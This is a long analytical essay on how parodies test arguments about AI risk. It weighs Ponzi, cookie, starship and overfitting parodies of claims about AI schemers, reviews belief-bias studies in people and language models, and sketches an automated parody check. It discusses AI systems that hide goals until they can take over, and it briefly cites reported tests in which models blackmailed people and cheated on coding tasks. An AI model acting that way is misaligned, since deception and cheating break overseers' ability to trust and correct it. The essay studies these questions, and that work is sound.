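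| 4 | So future AI will be nice too. | So the next investors will get 144% too. |

Another character, the Epistemologist, objects that nobody has observed the step from past to future returns either. "Bankman is honest" and "Bankman is scheming" are both theories about something hidden, and both fit the record, because a fraudster pays the first investors to attract more. It is reasonable to expect the next electron to weigh the same as all the others because electrons, unlike investment firms, have no known inner parts and no motives.

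The spokesman also complains that the Epistemologist's theory is unfalsifiable because it doesn't say when the firm will collapse. The Epistemologist replies that a theory isn't more likely to be true just because it is easier to refute. If one person says a coin always lands heads and another says it is fair, the next toss has a 50% chance of refuting the first claim and no chance of refuting the second.

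Yudkowsky then describes stages that AI might go through. The earliest models can't think seriously about taking over. Later ones talk about it clumsily, and their developers train them to stop. The next models are smart enough to hide such goals, and the last ones act because they calculate that they will win. A good record in the early stages would be weak evidence about how models will behave in the last one.

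The most common objection was that a real empiricist would look at more than Bankman's own returns, because experience shows that people who offer such deals are usually frauds and that hardly anyone earns 20% every year. One commenter replied that an empiricist still needs theory to decide whether to compare Bankman with his own past or with other people who made similar promises.

That reply is right, but the objection identifies a relevant difference. We distrust Bankman because there have been many Ponzi schemes, but there has been no superhuman AI that behaved well until it could take over. So the parody shows that a good record is weak evidence when a deceiver would produce the same record, but not that AI systems are probably deceivers. A reader who is already confident that Bankman is a crook can easily carry some of that confidence over to AI without noticing.

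Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had invented an opponent. One reviewer looked for people who had made the spokesman's argument in 2024 and found none. Someone else suggested *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, but the reviewer disagreed, because Barnett and colleagues compare how well two theories about hidden motives fit the evidence. The spokesman refuses to make that kind of comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI misbehavior, such as models blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks or praising Hitler, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are distinctly human failings, so they fit a theory of human-like drives better. The reviewer thought one could reply that an alien mind would also use human language to threaten or persuade people.

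But another part of their essay is closer to the parody. They write that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone, though they think the book's theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch it. A theory in which weak models can't plot and strong ones hide their plotting doesn't predict that. Such a theory is also harder to test, which is their complaint, but the coin example applies here too.

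### Cookies and enhanced humans

Barnett and colleagues also wrote parodies, including one of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that many possible goals could make an AI enjoy acting nice, and that most of them would lead to disaster if a powerful AI pursued them hard. In the parody, a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office. Many possible goals could lead someone to share cookies, and one could even say that most of them aren't generous. By the same reasoning, you should suspect the coworker of trying to poison everyone.

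The obvious reply is that we know a lot about coworkers. Billions of people have shared food, very few of them were poisoners, and we are human ourselves and know why we bake. We have no such knowledge of a new kind of mind. Even so, the parody shows that we can infer very little from the number of possible motives, since our trust in coworkers rests entirely on what we know about people.

In both the cookie parody and the Ponzi scheme parody, someone hands out something nice, and the behavior alone doesn't reveal why. We trust the baker and distrust Bankman because of what we know about people who bring cookies and people who promise 20% a year. Neither parody can show whether an advanced AI is more like the baker or Bankman. Barnett and colleagues conclude that hidden malice in AI is implausible without specific evidence, but this presumption comes from experience with people, and whether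 AI is enough like people for it to apply is part of the dispute.

Their second parody concerns the claim that humanity will get only "one try" at aligning a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can test our methods on an AI before it is able to kill us, but that the methods must already work by the time it is. Barnett and colleagues imagine many generations of genetic engineering that end with humans who could easily defeat everyone else. At some point we would lose the ability to stop these humans too. But Barnett and colleagues say it would be wrong to claim that we get only one try, because we could observe the intermediate generations and correct mistakes.

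Yudkowsky and Soares had answered a similar point about gradual progress with a story about captive dragons. How quickly the dragons grow hardly matters if they all join in burning you once they mature. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so we can't know whether slow growth would make them safer. But nobody has bred humans who could defeat the rest of us either, so nobody knows that the conclusion of their own parody is false. Intermediate generations would help only if they showed us the faults that would matter later.

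The parody is more effective against Yudkowsky in particular, because he favors enhancing human intelligence. Gyges quotes him as saying that human genetic engineering "literally is the solution to the alignment problem". Yudkowsky can answer that enhanced humans would start out with human motives, whereas AI would not. If he is right about AI, this difference is relevant, but it makes the danger depend on what the motives are like, not just on having a single try.

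### An alien starship a hundred miles long

In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press. He called extinction a distant possibility "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and concluded that we should go ahead with developing AI. Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), reduced this to the argument that the situation is completely uncertain, therefore it'll be fine. He then looked for the missing step, and tested three candidates by applying them to the case of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

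| Possible reasoning | About AI | About the starship |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | Things almost never kill humanity, and nobody has strong evidence that AI will, so it almost certainly won't. | Nobody has strong evidence that the ship will kill us either, so it almost certainly won't. |
| Counting futures | There are a hundred possible futures, and extinction is only one, so its chance is 1%. | There are a hundred possible reasons for the visit, and killing everyone is only one, so its chance is 1%. |
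| Proof | Nobody can prove that AI will kill everyone, so we should treat the chance as zero. | Nobody can prove that the ship will kill everyone, so we should treat the chance as zero. |

Nobody knows that the ship would kill us, so "it won't kill us" might turn out to be true. But the claim that we needn't worry about it is clearly false. The parody therefore works only against an argument about how worried to be, which is what Cowen was offering.

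Someone who thinks AI risk is low could argue that AI is an invention, and that none of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed everyone. Alexander answers that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human ancestry, and the predecessor died out each time. The first comparison gives a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%, so anyone relying on one of them has to argue that it is the right comparison.

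The second candidate is a counting argument for optimism. It counts possible futures and concludes that the risk of disaster is negligible, although counting possible goals makes disaster look nearly certain. It has the same flaw as counting goals, because anyone can lower the estimated risk by splitting the harmless futures more finely. Alexander's example is a future in which the aliens' religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years.

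The third candidate has a real precedent. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors reported no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, and the virus did spread that way.

Cowen also gives reasons that the two-step version leaves out. He thinks going ahead with fire was good on balance. He also argues that destruction is easier to describe than a future that works, so people who speculate for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism. A defender could add that developers build AI in steps and can correct it as they go, whereas nobody built the starship. These differences are relevant, but each depends on knowing something about how AI will go. If Cowen relies on them, he can't also dismiss his opponents by saying that nobody knows anything. The parody still works against the step from ignorance to safety, but it doesn't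 show whether his other reasons are good.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is no better. He says that if you know nothing about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%, but three rival theories about the starship would then have a total probability of 150%. His estimate of a 33% chance of extinction from AI doesn't come from this rule, and he says it took a lot of thought.

### Why some of these parodies are harder to answer

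Most of the replies add a fact about how something came about or how it works, such as what natural selection can detect, how few people a corporation employs, or how often steady high returns turn out to be fraud. The parodies are hardest to answer when the target argument includes no such facts. Working proteins and elephants' legs are counterexamples to the reasoning of an argument that relies only on the number of possible minds, but they aren't parallel to an argument that includes the premise that training rewards behavior and can't detect motives.

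A parody is also a better test when people can check that its conclusion is false. The conclusions about proteins and legs are easy to check. The corporation and genetic engineering parodies are about events that haven't happened, so readers who already fear those events can accept the parody's conclusion and still accept the argument.

The Ponzi scheme and the starship are weak in a different way, because critics can deny that real optimists reason like the people in those stories. The reasoning itself is clearly bad, since hardly anyone would invest with Bankman or ignore the ship. Alexander quotes Cowen at length, so readers can judge how well the three candidates fit. Yudkowsky doesn't quote anyone who argued like the spokesman, and two years later his readers still disagreed about whether such a person existed.

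## When a parody refutes an argument and when it only weakens it

Readers can agree that nobody should invest with Bankman and still disagree about whether the story counts against anyone's view of AI. For a parody to refute an argument outright, four things have to be true:

1. The target argument has a fixed form that its defender accepts.
2. The parody's premises are at least as well supported as the target's.
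3. People know that the parody's conclusion is false, and their grounds for this don't depend on the argument in dispute.
4. No relevant difference between the two arguments remains.

### Why a critic needs all four

If an argument's form isn't fixed, its defender can change it after hearing the parody. Hubinger answered Belrose and Pope by saying that he had never counted functions. If that is true, their parody refuted an argument he didn't make. The critic isn't always at fault for such a mismatch, because an argument that exists only in talks and comment threads may have no settled form to copy. The critic can then fairly ask for one before anyone relies on the conclusion.

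A parody with weaker premises than its target may reach a false conclusion because of those premises. The philosopher James Fieser parodied the argument that we should accept that God exists because life-sustaining conditions on Earth are probable if God exists and improbable otherwise. In his parody, we should accept that aliens brought pyramid-building technology because the technology is probable if they did and improbable otherwise. But archaeologists have found the Egyptians' quarries and the village where the builders lived, so the technology isn't improbable without aliens. A defender of the original argument can reject that premise and keep the reasoning. In the terms of *The Ontological Argument and the Devil*, the two arguments are not dialectically parallel. A royal flush at poker would make a better parody, because it is certain if a wizard arranged the hand and very improbable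 otherwise, yet nobody should conclude that a wizard arranged it.

A critic's grounds for rejecting the parody's conclusion must not depend on already rejecting the original argument, or the criticism is circular. Suppose a critic said that Carlsmith's reasoning would also make today's chatbots schemers, which they obviously aren't. The evidence that they aren't is mostly good behavior, and a schemer would behave well too, so someone convinced by the counting argument has no reason to reject the parody's conclusion. The critic has shown only that the same reasoning supports both conclusions, and a reader may accept both, as some readers did with Grace's parody about corporations. Overfitting is a better subject for a parody because a test on new data reveals it, whatever anyone thinks of counting arguments.

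The hardest thing to establish is that no relevant difference remains, since any two subjects differ in countless ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for reasoning by analogy. Adding up similarities doesn't work. An example from Peter Achinstein compares "has the same color as" among swans with "has the same length as" among line segments. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect this of lines of the same length. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed that an analogy is unacceptable if we already know that something essential to the familiar case is missing from the other. By that standard, a defender of the target argument has to name what is missing, and the argument may then survive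 with an extra premise.

The parody about overfitting is harder to answer than the one about proteins. The reply to the protein parody was that natural selection removes useless proteins, while training can't detect bad motives. That reply doesn't work against the overfitting parody, because training can't detect overfitting either. With both overfitting and bad motives, something other than the training score decides which kind of network training produces. Byrnes's point that a capable model may already be able to scheme is the best candidate for a relevant difference between the two cases.

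### Four results of a successful parody

Suppose a visitor to an office building says that most of its doors are locked, so the next door Maria tries will be locked. A colleague replies that most phone numbers belong to strangers, so the next person Maria calls will be a stranger. The next person she calls is her sister. Whether this refutes the visitor's argument or only weakens it depends on what the visitor meant.

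If the visitor meant that the conclusion follows with certainty, Maria's call to her sister shows that the argument's form is invalid. If the visitor meant only that the door will probably be locked, one call proves little, because improbable things happen. But Maria's phone bill shows that she nearly always calls people she knows, so the visitor's default rule, "expect the most common kind", is unreliable for predicting what Maria chooses.

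The visitor might then say that most of the doors on Maria's usual route are locked. The colleague's parody doesn't fit this version, because most of the numbers Maria usually calls don't belong to strangers. The parody has ruled out one version of the argument, and the visitor needs evidence about her route to support the new one.

The parody also exposes a hidden premise, that Maria picks doors regardless of whether they are locked. This would be true of a security guard checking every door, but not of someone going to her own desk.

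Arguments about AI seldom claim certainty, so parodies of them seldom show that their form is invalid. The overfitting parody achieved the other three results. It showed that "expect the most numerous kind" is an unreliable rule for predicting what SGD finds. It ruled out the version of the counting argument that counts functions, but not the version that counts parameter settings. It also exposed the premise that being schemer-like doesn't make a goal more or less likely to come out of SGD. Grace's parody about corporations mainly exposed the premise about scale.

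### "Other things equal" and "absent further information"

The strict counting argument is about what to expect "other things equal", and the hazy one is about what deserves weight when there is no further reason. Both use defeasible reasoning, in which the premises support the conclusion but new information can remove that support. In a valid deductive argument, the conclusion follows no matter what premises are added.

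The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two ways new information can defeat a reason for a belief. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If the painter tells you it is white, you have a reason to deny that it is red, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If you instead notice a red lamp shining on the wall, you lose your reason for thinking it is red but gain no reason to deny it, since a red wall would look red in that light too. Pollock called this an undercutting defeater.

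When a network gets 92% on new pictures, the score rebuts the claim that this network overfits badly, but it has no direct bearing on whether some other model schemes. The undercutting part might carry over, namely the discovery that SGD favors some functions so strongly that counting functions is a poor guide to what training produces. If SGD favors some goals just as strongly, counting schemer-like goals is a poor guide too. This would remove a reason to expect schemers without giving any reason to expect well-meaning models.

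Exceptions don't refute a claim that is only meant to hold other things equal. "Birds fly" could still be true, in its ordinary sense, if a freak accident left only flightless birds alive. Similarly, someone could keep saying "other things equal, expect overfitting" however many networks generalize. But if no number of exceptions would count against the claim, we can't use it to predict what the next network will do. To apply the strict argument to a real model, we would need to know that other things are equal. Carlsmith himself points out that at least one thing isn't, because scheming requires extra reasoning.

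A conclusion that holds only "absent further information" depends on what people know, so it can be reasonable when it is drawn and out of date later. The parody can't show that it was unreasonable at the time. But for the same reason, the hazy argument loses force as people learn more about training, even if nobody finds a mistake in it.

It also matters whether we would expect to know about something if it existed. If an airline's database lists no flight at noon, we can conclude that there is none, because the airline lists all its flights. Nobody has a complete list of SGD's biases, so not having identified one that works against schemers is only weak evidence that there isn't one. People who assume that no unknown bias works in schemers' favor have equally weak evidence.

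### How much one failure should change a belief

A parody that doesn't refute an argument can still be evidence against it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that a pattern of reasoning is reliable, and that the chance of it failing in a parallel case is 10% if it is reliable and 70% if it isn't. Seeing it fail in that case lowers the probability that it is reliable from 50% to 12.5%.

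Imagine 80 patterns, 40 of them reliable. We would expect 4 of the reliable ones and 28 of the unreliable ones to fail, so 4 of the 32 failures come from reliable patterns. As a formula,

chance that the pattern is reliable = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5%.

Suppose there is also a 50% chance that the parallel is irrelevant, in which case the probability of a failure is 0.5 whether or not the pattern is reliable. Of the 40 reliable patterns, 20 have a relevant parallel and 2 of those fail. The other 20 have an irrelevant parallel and 10 of those fail, for a total of 12 failures. The same calculation for the unreliable patterns gives 14 + 10 = 24 failures. So 12 of the 36 failures come from reliable patterns, and the chance that the pattern is reliable after a failure is 33%.

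Doubt about whether the parallel is relevant therefore makes the parody much weaker, but the parody still counts against the argument. To get back to 50%, a defender would have to show that the parallel is certainly irrelevant. Further failures lower the chance more, provided they are independent. With the same doubt about each one, a second failure lowers it from 33% to 20% and a third to 11%.

So far the model covers only whether the reasoning is reliable, but we usually care more about whether the conclusion is true. Suppose the chance of scheming is 60% if counting is reliable, and still 10% for other reasons if it isn't. We would start at 35%. The clearly relevant failure would lower this to about 16%, and the doubtful one to about 27%. No number of failures could lower it below 10%, because the parody doesn't affect the other reasons.

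Some philosophers would object that a failure on one subject can't change the probability of a claim about another. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) describes Paul Bartha's view that even the strongest argument by analogy can only make a claim plausible, not provide evidence for it. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) argues instead that an analogy can provide evidence through something general that links the two cases, and that even a slight link gives some support. For overfitting and scheming, the link would have to be some bias of SGD that affects both, and people disagree about whether such a bias exists.

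Another difficulty is that most of Belrose and Pope's readers already knew that networks generalize, and a fact someone is already certain of can't change any probability in the formula. But many of those readers may not have noticed that counting implied the opposite. The starting figure of 50% therefore has to represent how reliable counting would have seemed to them if they had ignored the fact that networks generalize.

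### Choosing which parallels to mention

The model also applies only if the critic didn't go looking for a failure. Suppose the critic checks 20 independent and clearly relevant cases and mentions only one where the pattern failed. A reliable pattern that fails 10% of the time still has an 88% chance of failing at least once in 20 tries, and an unreliable one is almost certain to. Hearing about one failure should then lower the chance that the pattern is reliable from 50% to only about 47%. Belrose and Pope can answer the worry that they searched for a failure fairly well, since overfitting concerns the same training procedure as scheming, and there aren't many other cases that close.

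Defenders of counting arguments can also pick favorable examples, because counting often gives the right answer. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a reviewer gave the example of a lottery. Most tickets don't win, so yours probably won't, and this inference works because every ticket has the same chance of winning.

Physics has a more impressive example. Suppose a wall confines a gas to the left half of a box. When someone removes the wall, the gas spreads evenly through the box and doesn't gather on the left again. Counting seems to explain why. If the box held only 100 molecules, there would be 2^100 (about 10^30) ways to divide them between the halves. Only one puts them all on the left, while about 96% put between 40 and 60 on each side. A real gas has vastly more molecules, so nearly all its arrangements look even. *Typicality in the foundations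 of statistical physics and Born's rule* (2019) gives an explanation that goes back to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann: most arrangements that start in one half end up among the even ones because there are so many more of those.

Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether Boltzmann's count is enough to explain why a gas spreads out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023), it isn't. The count would be the same if the molecules never moved, and then the gas would stay on the left forever. *Reconceptualising equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics and characterising its existence* (2015) rejects the explanation because it leaves out how the system moves.

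*The Ergodic Hypothesis* (2023) defends the counting argument about a gas by adding the premise that the gas's motion preserves measure. If we follow any set of possible states forward in time, the set may change shape but keeps its size. If one kind of state also takes up nearly all the space of possible states, almost every system spends almost all its time in that kind of state. Counting works for the gas because this premise is a known fact about how gases move.

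Training doesn't have to preserve measure. In the formula with a single parameter *w*, training moved *w* toward 3. If *w* starts anywhere between 1 and 2, one step of gradient descent moves it to between 1.8 and 2.4, which shrinks the range from 1 to 0.6. After ten steps, the range is only about 0.006 wide and lies close to 3. The size of a region can still matter, since randomly guessed networks that fit their training data also generalize to some extent. But citing the gas to support a counting argument about training relies on a crucial premise, that measure is preserved, which holds for the gas but not for gradient descent.

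Gyges gives an example from computer science in which counting misleads. The No Free Lunch theorems show that any two optimization methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. Some methods still do better than others in practice, because the problems people want to solve resemble each other much more than randomly chosen problems would.

Counting works when a process is equally likely to produce each possibility, as a lottery is, and it can fail badly when the process favors some kinds over others. So before using a count, we need to ask which of these cases the target belongs to. Because SGD produces both overfitting and scheming, it is reasonable to put them in the same class until someone shows otherwise. But SGD could strongly favor simple functions and still be equally likely to produce either of two equally simple goals. Counting would then be misleading for functions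 but reasonable for those goals. Nobody has shown that SGD is equally likely to produce such goals, but the success of networks at addition and image recognition doesn't rule it out.

### Three counting arguments compared

The strict argument comes closest to being refuted outright. A defender could appeal to Byrnes's point about capable models, but that point isn't part of the strict argument, so the defender would be making a new argument.

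The hazy argument is harder to refute because "substantial weight" is vague and the argument was meant only for people who lack further information. Carlsmith's example of Bob's dinner supports it to that extent. The parody still weakens it by showing how far the same starting point can be from the truth.

The parody doesn't work against the version that counts parameter settings. It would need the premise that most settings that fit the training data overfit, and the experiments with random networks suggest this is false, at least for small networks. But the parody's failure doesn't make this version a good argument for expecting schemers, because nobody has estimated what share of those settings produce them.

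| | Strict | Hazy | Parameter-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fixed form that a defender accepts? | The form is fixed, but Carlsmith doesn't rely on it. | Partly: "substantial weight" is vague. | No, nobody has set it out in full. |
| Are the parody's premises at least as well supported? | Yes | Yes | No, the main premise seems to be false. |
| Is the parody's conclusion known to be false? | Yes, if it is about what to expect in practice. | Only in hindsight | There is no false conclusion to use. |
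| Is there a relevant difference? | None that the argument mentions | Possibly, if capable models can already scheme | The parody fails before this matters. |
| Verdict | Refuted as a guide to what training produces | Weakened | Untouched, but unsupported |

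## How well people and language models judge an argument by its form

People may judge the counting argument by whether they already expect AI systems to scheme, rather than by its reasoning. Psychologists call this tendency to judge arguments by whether we believe their conclusions "belief bias". A parody might help, because it replaces the disputed conclusion with one that nearly everyone rejects.

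This argument sounds fine: no addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Its conclusion is also true, since alcohol is addictive too. But hardly anyone would accept another argument with the same form: no penguins can fly, and some birds can fly, so some penguins are not birds.

### What people accept when they believe the conclusion

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested whether students could set their beliefs aside, using the cigarette argument and others like it. In the first experiment, 24 students each judged four arguments, one for each combination of valid or invalid reasoning and a believable or unbelievable conclusion. Each argument appeared in a passage of about 80 words, written like a news article. The experimenters told the students to assume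 everything in the passage was true and to say yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

The valid arguments had the form "no A are B, some C are B, so some C are not A", which is valid because any C that is B can't be an A. The invalid ones had the same kind of premises but concluded that some A are not C, which is the mistake in the penguin argument. The experimenters made a conclusion unbelievable by swapping its terms, so that "some addictive things are not cigarettes" became "some cigarettes are not addictive". The table gives the share of students who accepted each kind of argument.

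| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, an argument's validity made no difference to the students' judgments when they believed its conclusion. When logic and belief conflicted, they were right 27% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

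The later experiments tested some explanations. In the second, one group saw only the premises, without the news article, and another didn't have to explain its answers. Neither change made a significant difference. In the third, the experimenters stressed logical necessity more and repeated the instruction at the end, but the students still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

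A successful parody moves the reader from the third row of the table to the fourth. Between those rows, acceptance drops from 92% to 8% in the first experiment and by more than 50 points in the others. These drops probably overstate the effect of a parody, because the students judged separate arguments on different subjects, and nobody showed them an argument together with its parody to see whether they changed their minds.

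Unbelievable conclusions also led students to reject many of the valid arguments. If a parody reaches a silly conclusion because of a false premise, readers may blame the reasoning instead, so they still need to check whether the fault is in the premises or the reasoning.

*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, compares two explanations for why belief matters more when an argument is invalid. One is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they don't believe it. The other is that they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. For example, some people may think it is enough that the premises about cigarettes don't contradict the conclusion. If the first explanation is right, a parody works by making readers check the logic they skipped.

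The students' explanations give some support to the idea that people's judgments depend on which part of an argument they attend to. In the second experiment, 29 of the students who had to explain their answers accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of them mentioned both premises. Of the 19 who rejected such an argument, only one mentioned both. Lambell, Evans and Handley, in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task*, add that in these experiments belief mainly influenced people who mentioned the conclusion first, while people who started from the premises reasoned better. But Evans and colleagues warn that some of the explanations may be rationalizations.

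Later experiments have found the same bias. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016), 157 people were slower and less accurate when an argument's validity conflicted with the believability of its conclusion. According to *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, belief affects judgments of invalid arguments more than valid ones, and psychologists have studied this difference extensively since 1983.

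Researchers disagree more about whether to call it a bias. In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues object to the assumption that people are either logical or led astray by their beliefs. They say probabilistic theories of reasoning don't need it. They have a point, since it is often sensible to doubt a premise when a valid argument leads to a conclusion that seems absurd. But Evans and colleagues had told their students to take the premises as true, and doubting a premise wouldn't explain why students accepted so many invalid arguments.

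### Whether language models do the same

Language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up the same habit. Lampinen and Dasgupta (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested leading models of the time alongside people. Both answered more accurately when the subject matter supported the correct inference. The models' answers also correlated with how long people took to respond.

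SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, included a 2026 task on separating content from formal reasoning. Teams built systems to judge whether syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments like the one about cigarettes, were valid. The organizers measured accuracy and how much the content changed the answers. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found that Qwen 3 4B, a model with about four billion parameters, reasoned poorly about syllogisms and that their content strongly affected its answers. The model was more useful for translating each argument into logical formulas, which a separate program then checked.

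Other teams also did better by removing the subject matter. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a method that first rewrites each argument as an abstract structure, much like the first step in writing a parody. The method substantially reduced the content effect and kept accuracy high. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports less content bias in small models after training them on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation.

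The UFAL-CUNI team warns that the main ranking measure is so sensitive, and the sample so small, that it can heavily penalize accurate systems that show little content effect. A model with four billion parameters is also tiny by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest models may find syllogisms easy. But arguments about alignment are longer and vaguer, so a model could judge every syllogism correctly and still overrate an essay whose conclusion it judges plausible.

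### Matching arguments by structure

The Law School Admission Test, which American law schools use to choose students, includes questions that test whether people can judge an argument by its form. The candidate reads a short argument and picks which of five others has the most similar reasoning. In some of these questions the original argument is flawed, and the candidate has to pick the one with the same flaw.

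Suppose the original is "everyone who trained finished the race, and Omar finished, so Omar trained". The right choice might be "all whales are mammals, and my dog is a mammal, so my dog is a whale". A tempting wrong choice would be "everyone who trained finished the race, and Omar trained, so Omar finished", which has the same topic but is valid.

A candidate who gets this right has recognized a parallel argument that someone else wrote. Writing a parody is harder, because the critic has to work out the form of an argument that may run to several pages and then find a subject that makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

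Some researchers have started to automate that last task. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn ordinary text into an argument graph, a diagram of how the claims bear on each other. The system first finds the parts of the argument, then selects the relevant ones. But a parody needs more than a diagram, because its force can depend on a single word such as "some" or "probably".

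In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) gave twelve leading models the related task of getting from a moral principle to a verdict and laying out the steps in between. They then tested whether the scores reflected reasoning or just the format of the answers. The same doubt would apply to a system that extracts the forms of arguments, since a neat list of numbered premises can still misstate the argument.

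### Judging alignment research

Even experts often disagree about which alignment research is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a test of whether AI models can predict which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers prefer. An Anthropic model wrote 135 proposals. Four researchers from a group of ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

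Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences agreed with those of others 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. To get clearer cases, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that another expert would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

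The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of the pairs, and the others scored between about 41% and 60%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so nearly all the models may have done no better than chance. These models included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

Some errors had nothing to do with the quality of the research. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs that shared a question rose by 17 points. Fable 5 did better on the other 74 pairs, getting 69% right.

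In the comments on *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models hadn't. One author replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgments. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

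A model can also misjudge whether plans are sound by approving nearly all of them, as *SoundnessBench* (2026) found with machine-learning proposals. With a standard prompt, the older open model LLaMA-3.3-70B recognized every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised the share of unsound proposals it recognized to 55.6%, but lowered the share of sound ones to 74.4%.

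TASTE and SoundnessBench concern research proposals. LMCA is a closer comparison for parodies, which test arguments, because it is a collection of 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test how well models judge arguments. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments, but four to six people independently rated about 50 of them and then discussed them for seven to eight hours.

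Epoch AI, a research group, explains that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because experts disagree, the highest realistic score is about 85. Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA with two other tests into an index, with a ceiling they put at about 91. Opus 5 got the highest score on the index, 73.6, but scored near chance on TASTE, so skill at rating arguments may not carry over to choosing research.

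A good LMCA score doesn't rule out belief bias. A model that shares the experts' opinions about AI risk could agree with many of their ratings just by favoring arguments whose conclusions it believes. Testing for this bias would require keeping the reasoning the same and changing the conclusion, as Evans and colleagues did.

### How an automated parody check could work

Suppose an AI system writes in a safety report that a well-meaning model would pass a certain test, and this model passed, so this model is well-meaning. A reader who trusts the model may accept this argument, but would probably object to the argument that a schemer would pass the test, and this model passed, so this model is a schemer. Both arguments have the same form as the argument that a billionaire could afford a cup of coffee, and Ana could afford one, so Ana is a billionaire. The form is "an F would do G, X did G,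 so X is an F".

Separate AI systems could produce and judge such parallels in four steps:

1. An extractor reads the original argument and writes down its form, including any premises that the argument needs but leaves unstated.
2. A writer, which sees only the form, fills it in with other subjects.
3. A judge, which sees only the parallels, rates how well each conclusion follows from its premises.
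4. A fact-checker finds out which of the parallels have true premises and false conclusions.

The judge never sees the original conclusion, so it can't favor the side it agrees with, but it could still have opinions about the parallels' conclusions. If all of those were absurd, a judge that behaved like Evans's students would reject about half of the valid parallels. The writer should therefore include believable conclusions, unbelievable ones and some with made-up words, such as "no blickets are daxes". If the form stays the same and the judge's ratings change with the subject, the ratings partly measure whether the judge believes the conclusion.

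Cooper and colleagues test a model's consistency by asking one copy how likely A is and another how likely A and B are together. The second answer should never be higher than the first. A parody check could similarly require that arguments of the same form get the same rating for their reasoning.

When an argument claims only that something is probable, the writer would need a list of subjects fixed in advance, and the fact-checker would count how often true premises came with a true conclusion. The system should also report every parallel it tried, so nobody can pick out only the embarrassing ones.

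The first step is probably the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the safety report had also stated that most models are well-meaning and that hardly any of the others pass the test. If the extractor leaves that out, the argument about Ana and the coffee no longer tests the report's argument. In a closer parallel, most people on a list are billionaires, hardly any of the others own a large yacht, and Ana is on the list and owns one. It would then be reasonable to conclude that she is probably a billionaire.

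The judge can't catch such an omission, because it never sees the original argument. Somebody needs to compare the extracted form with the original before the writer starts, and the argument's author should have a chance to object.

Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three systems each overlook a missing premise 10% of the time, all three will overlook it in one case in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but in one case in ten if they always make the same mistakes. Copies of one model would probably make nearly the same mistakes. Models from different companies might do better, but several models in the TASTE experiments overrated proposals that answered the prompt, so different models can share mistakes too.

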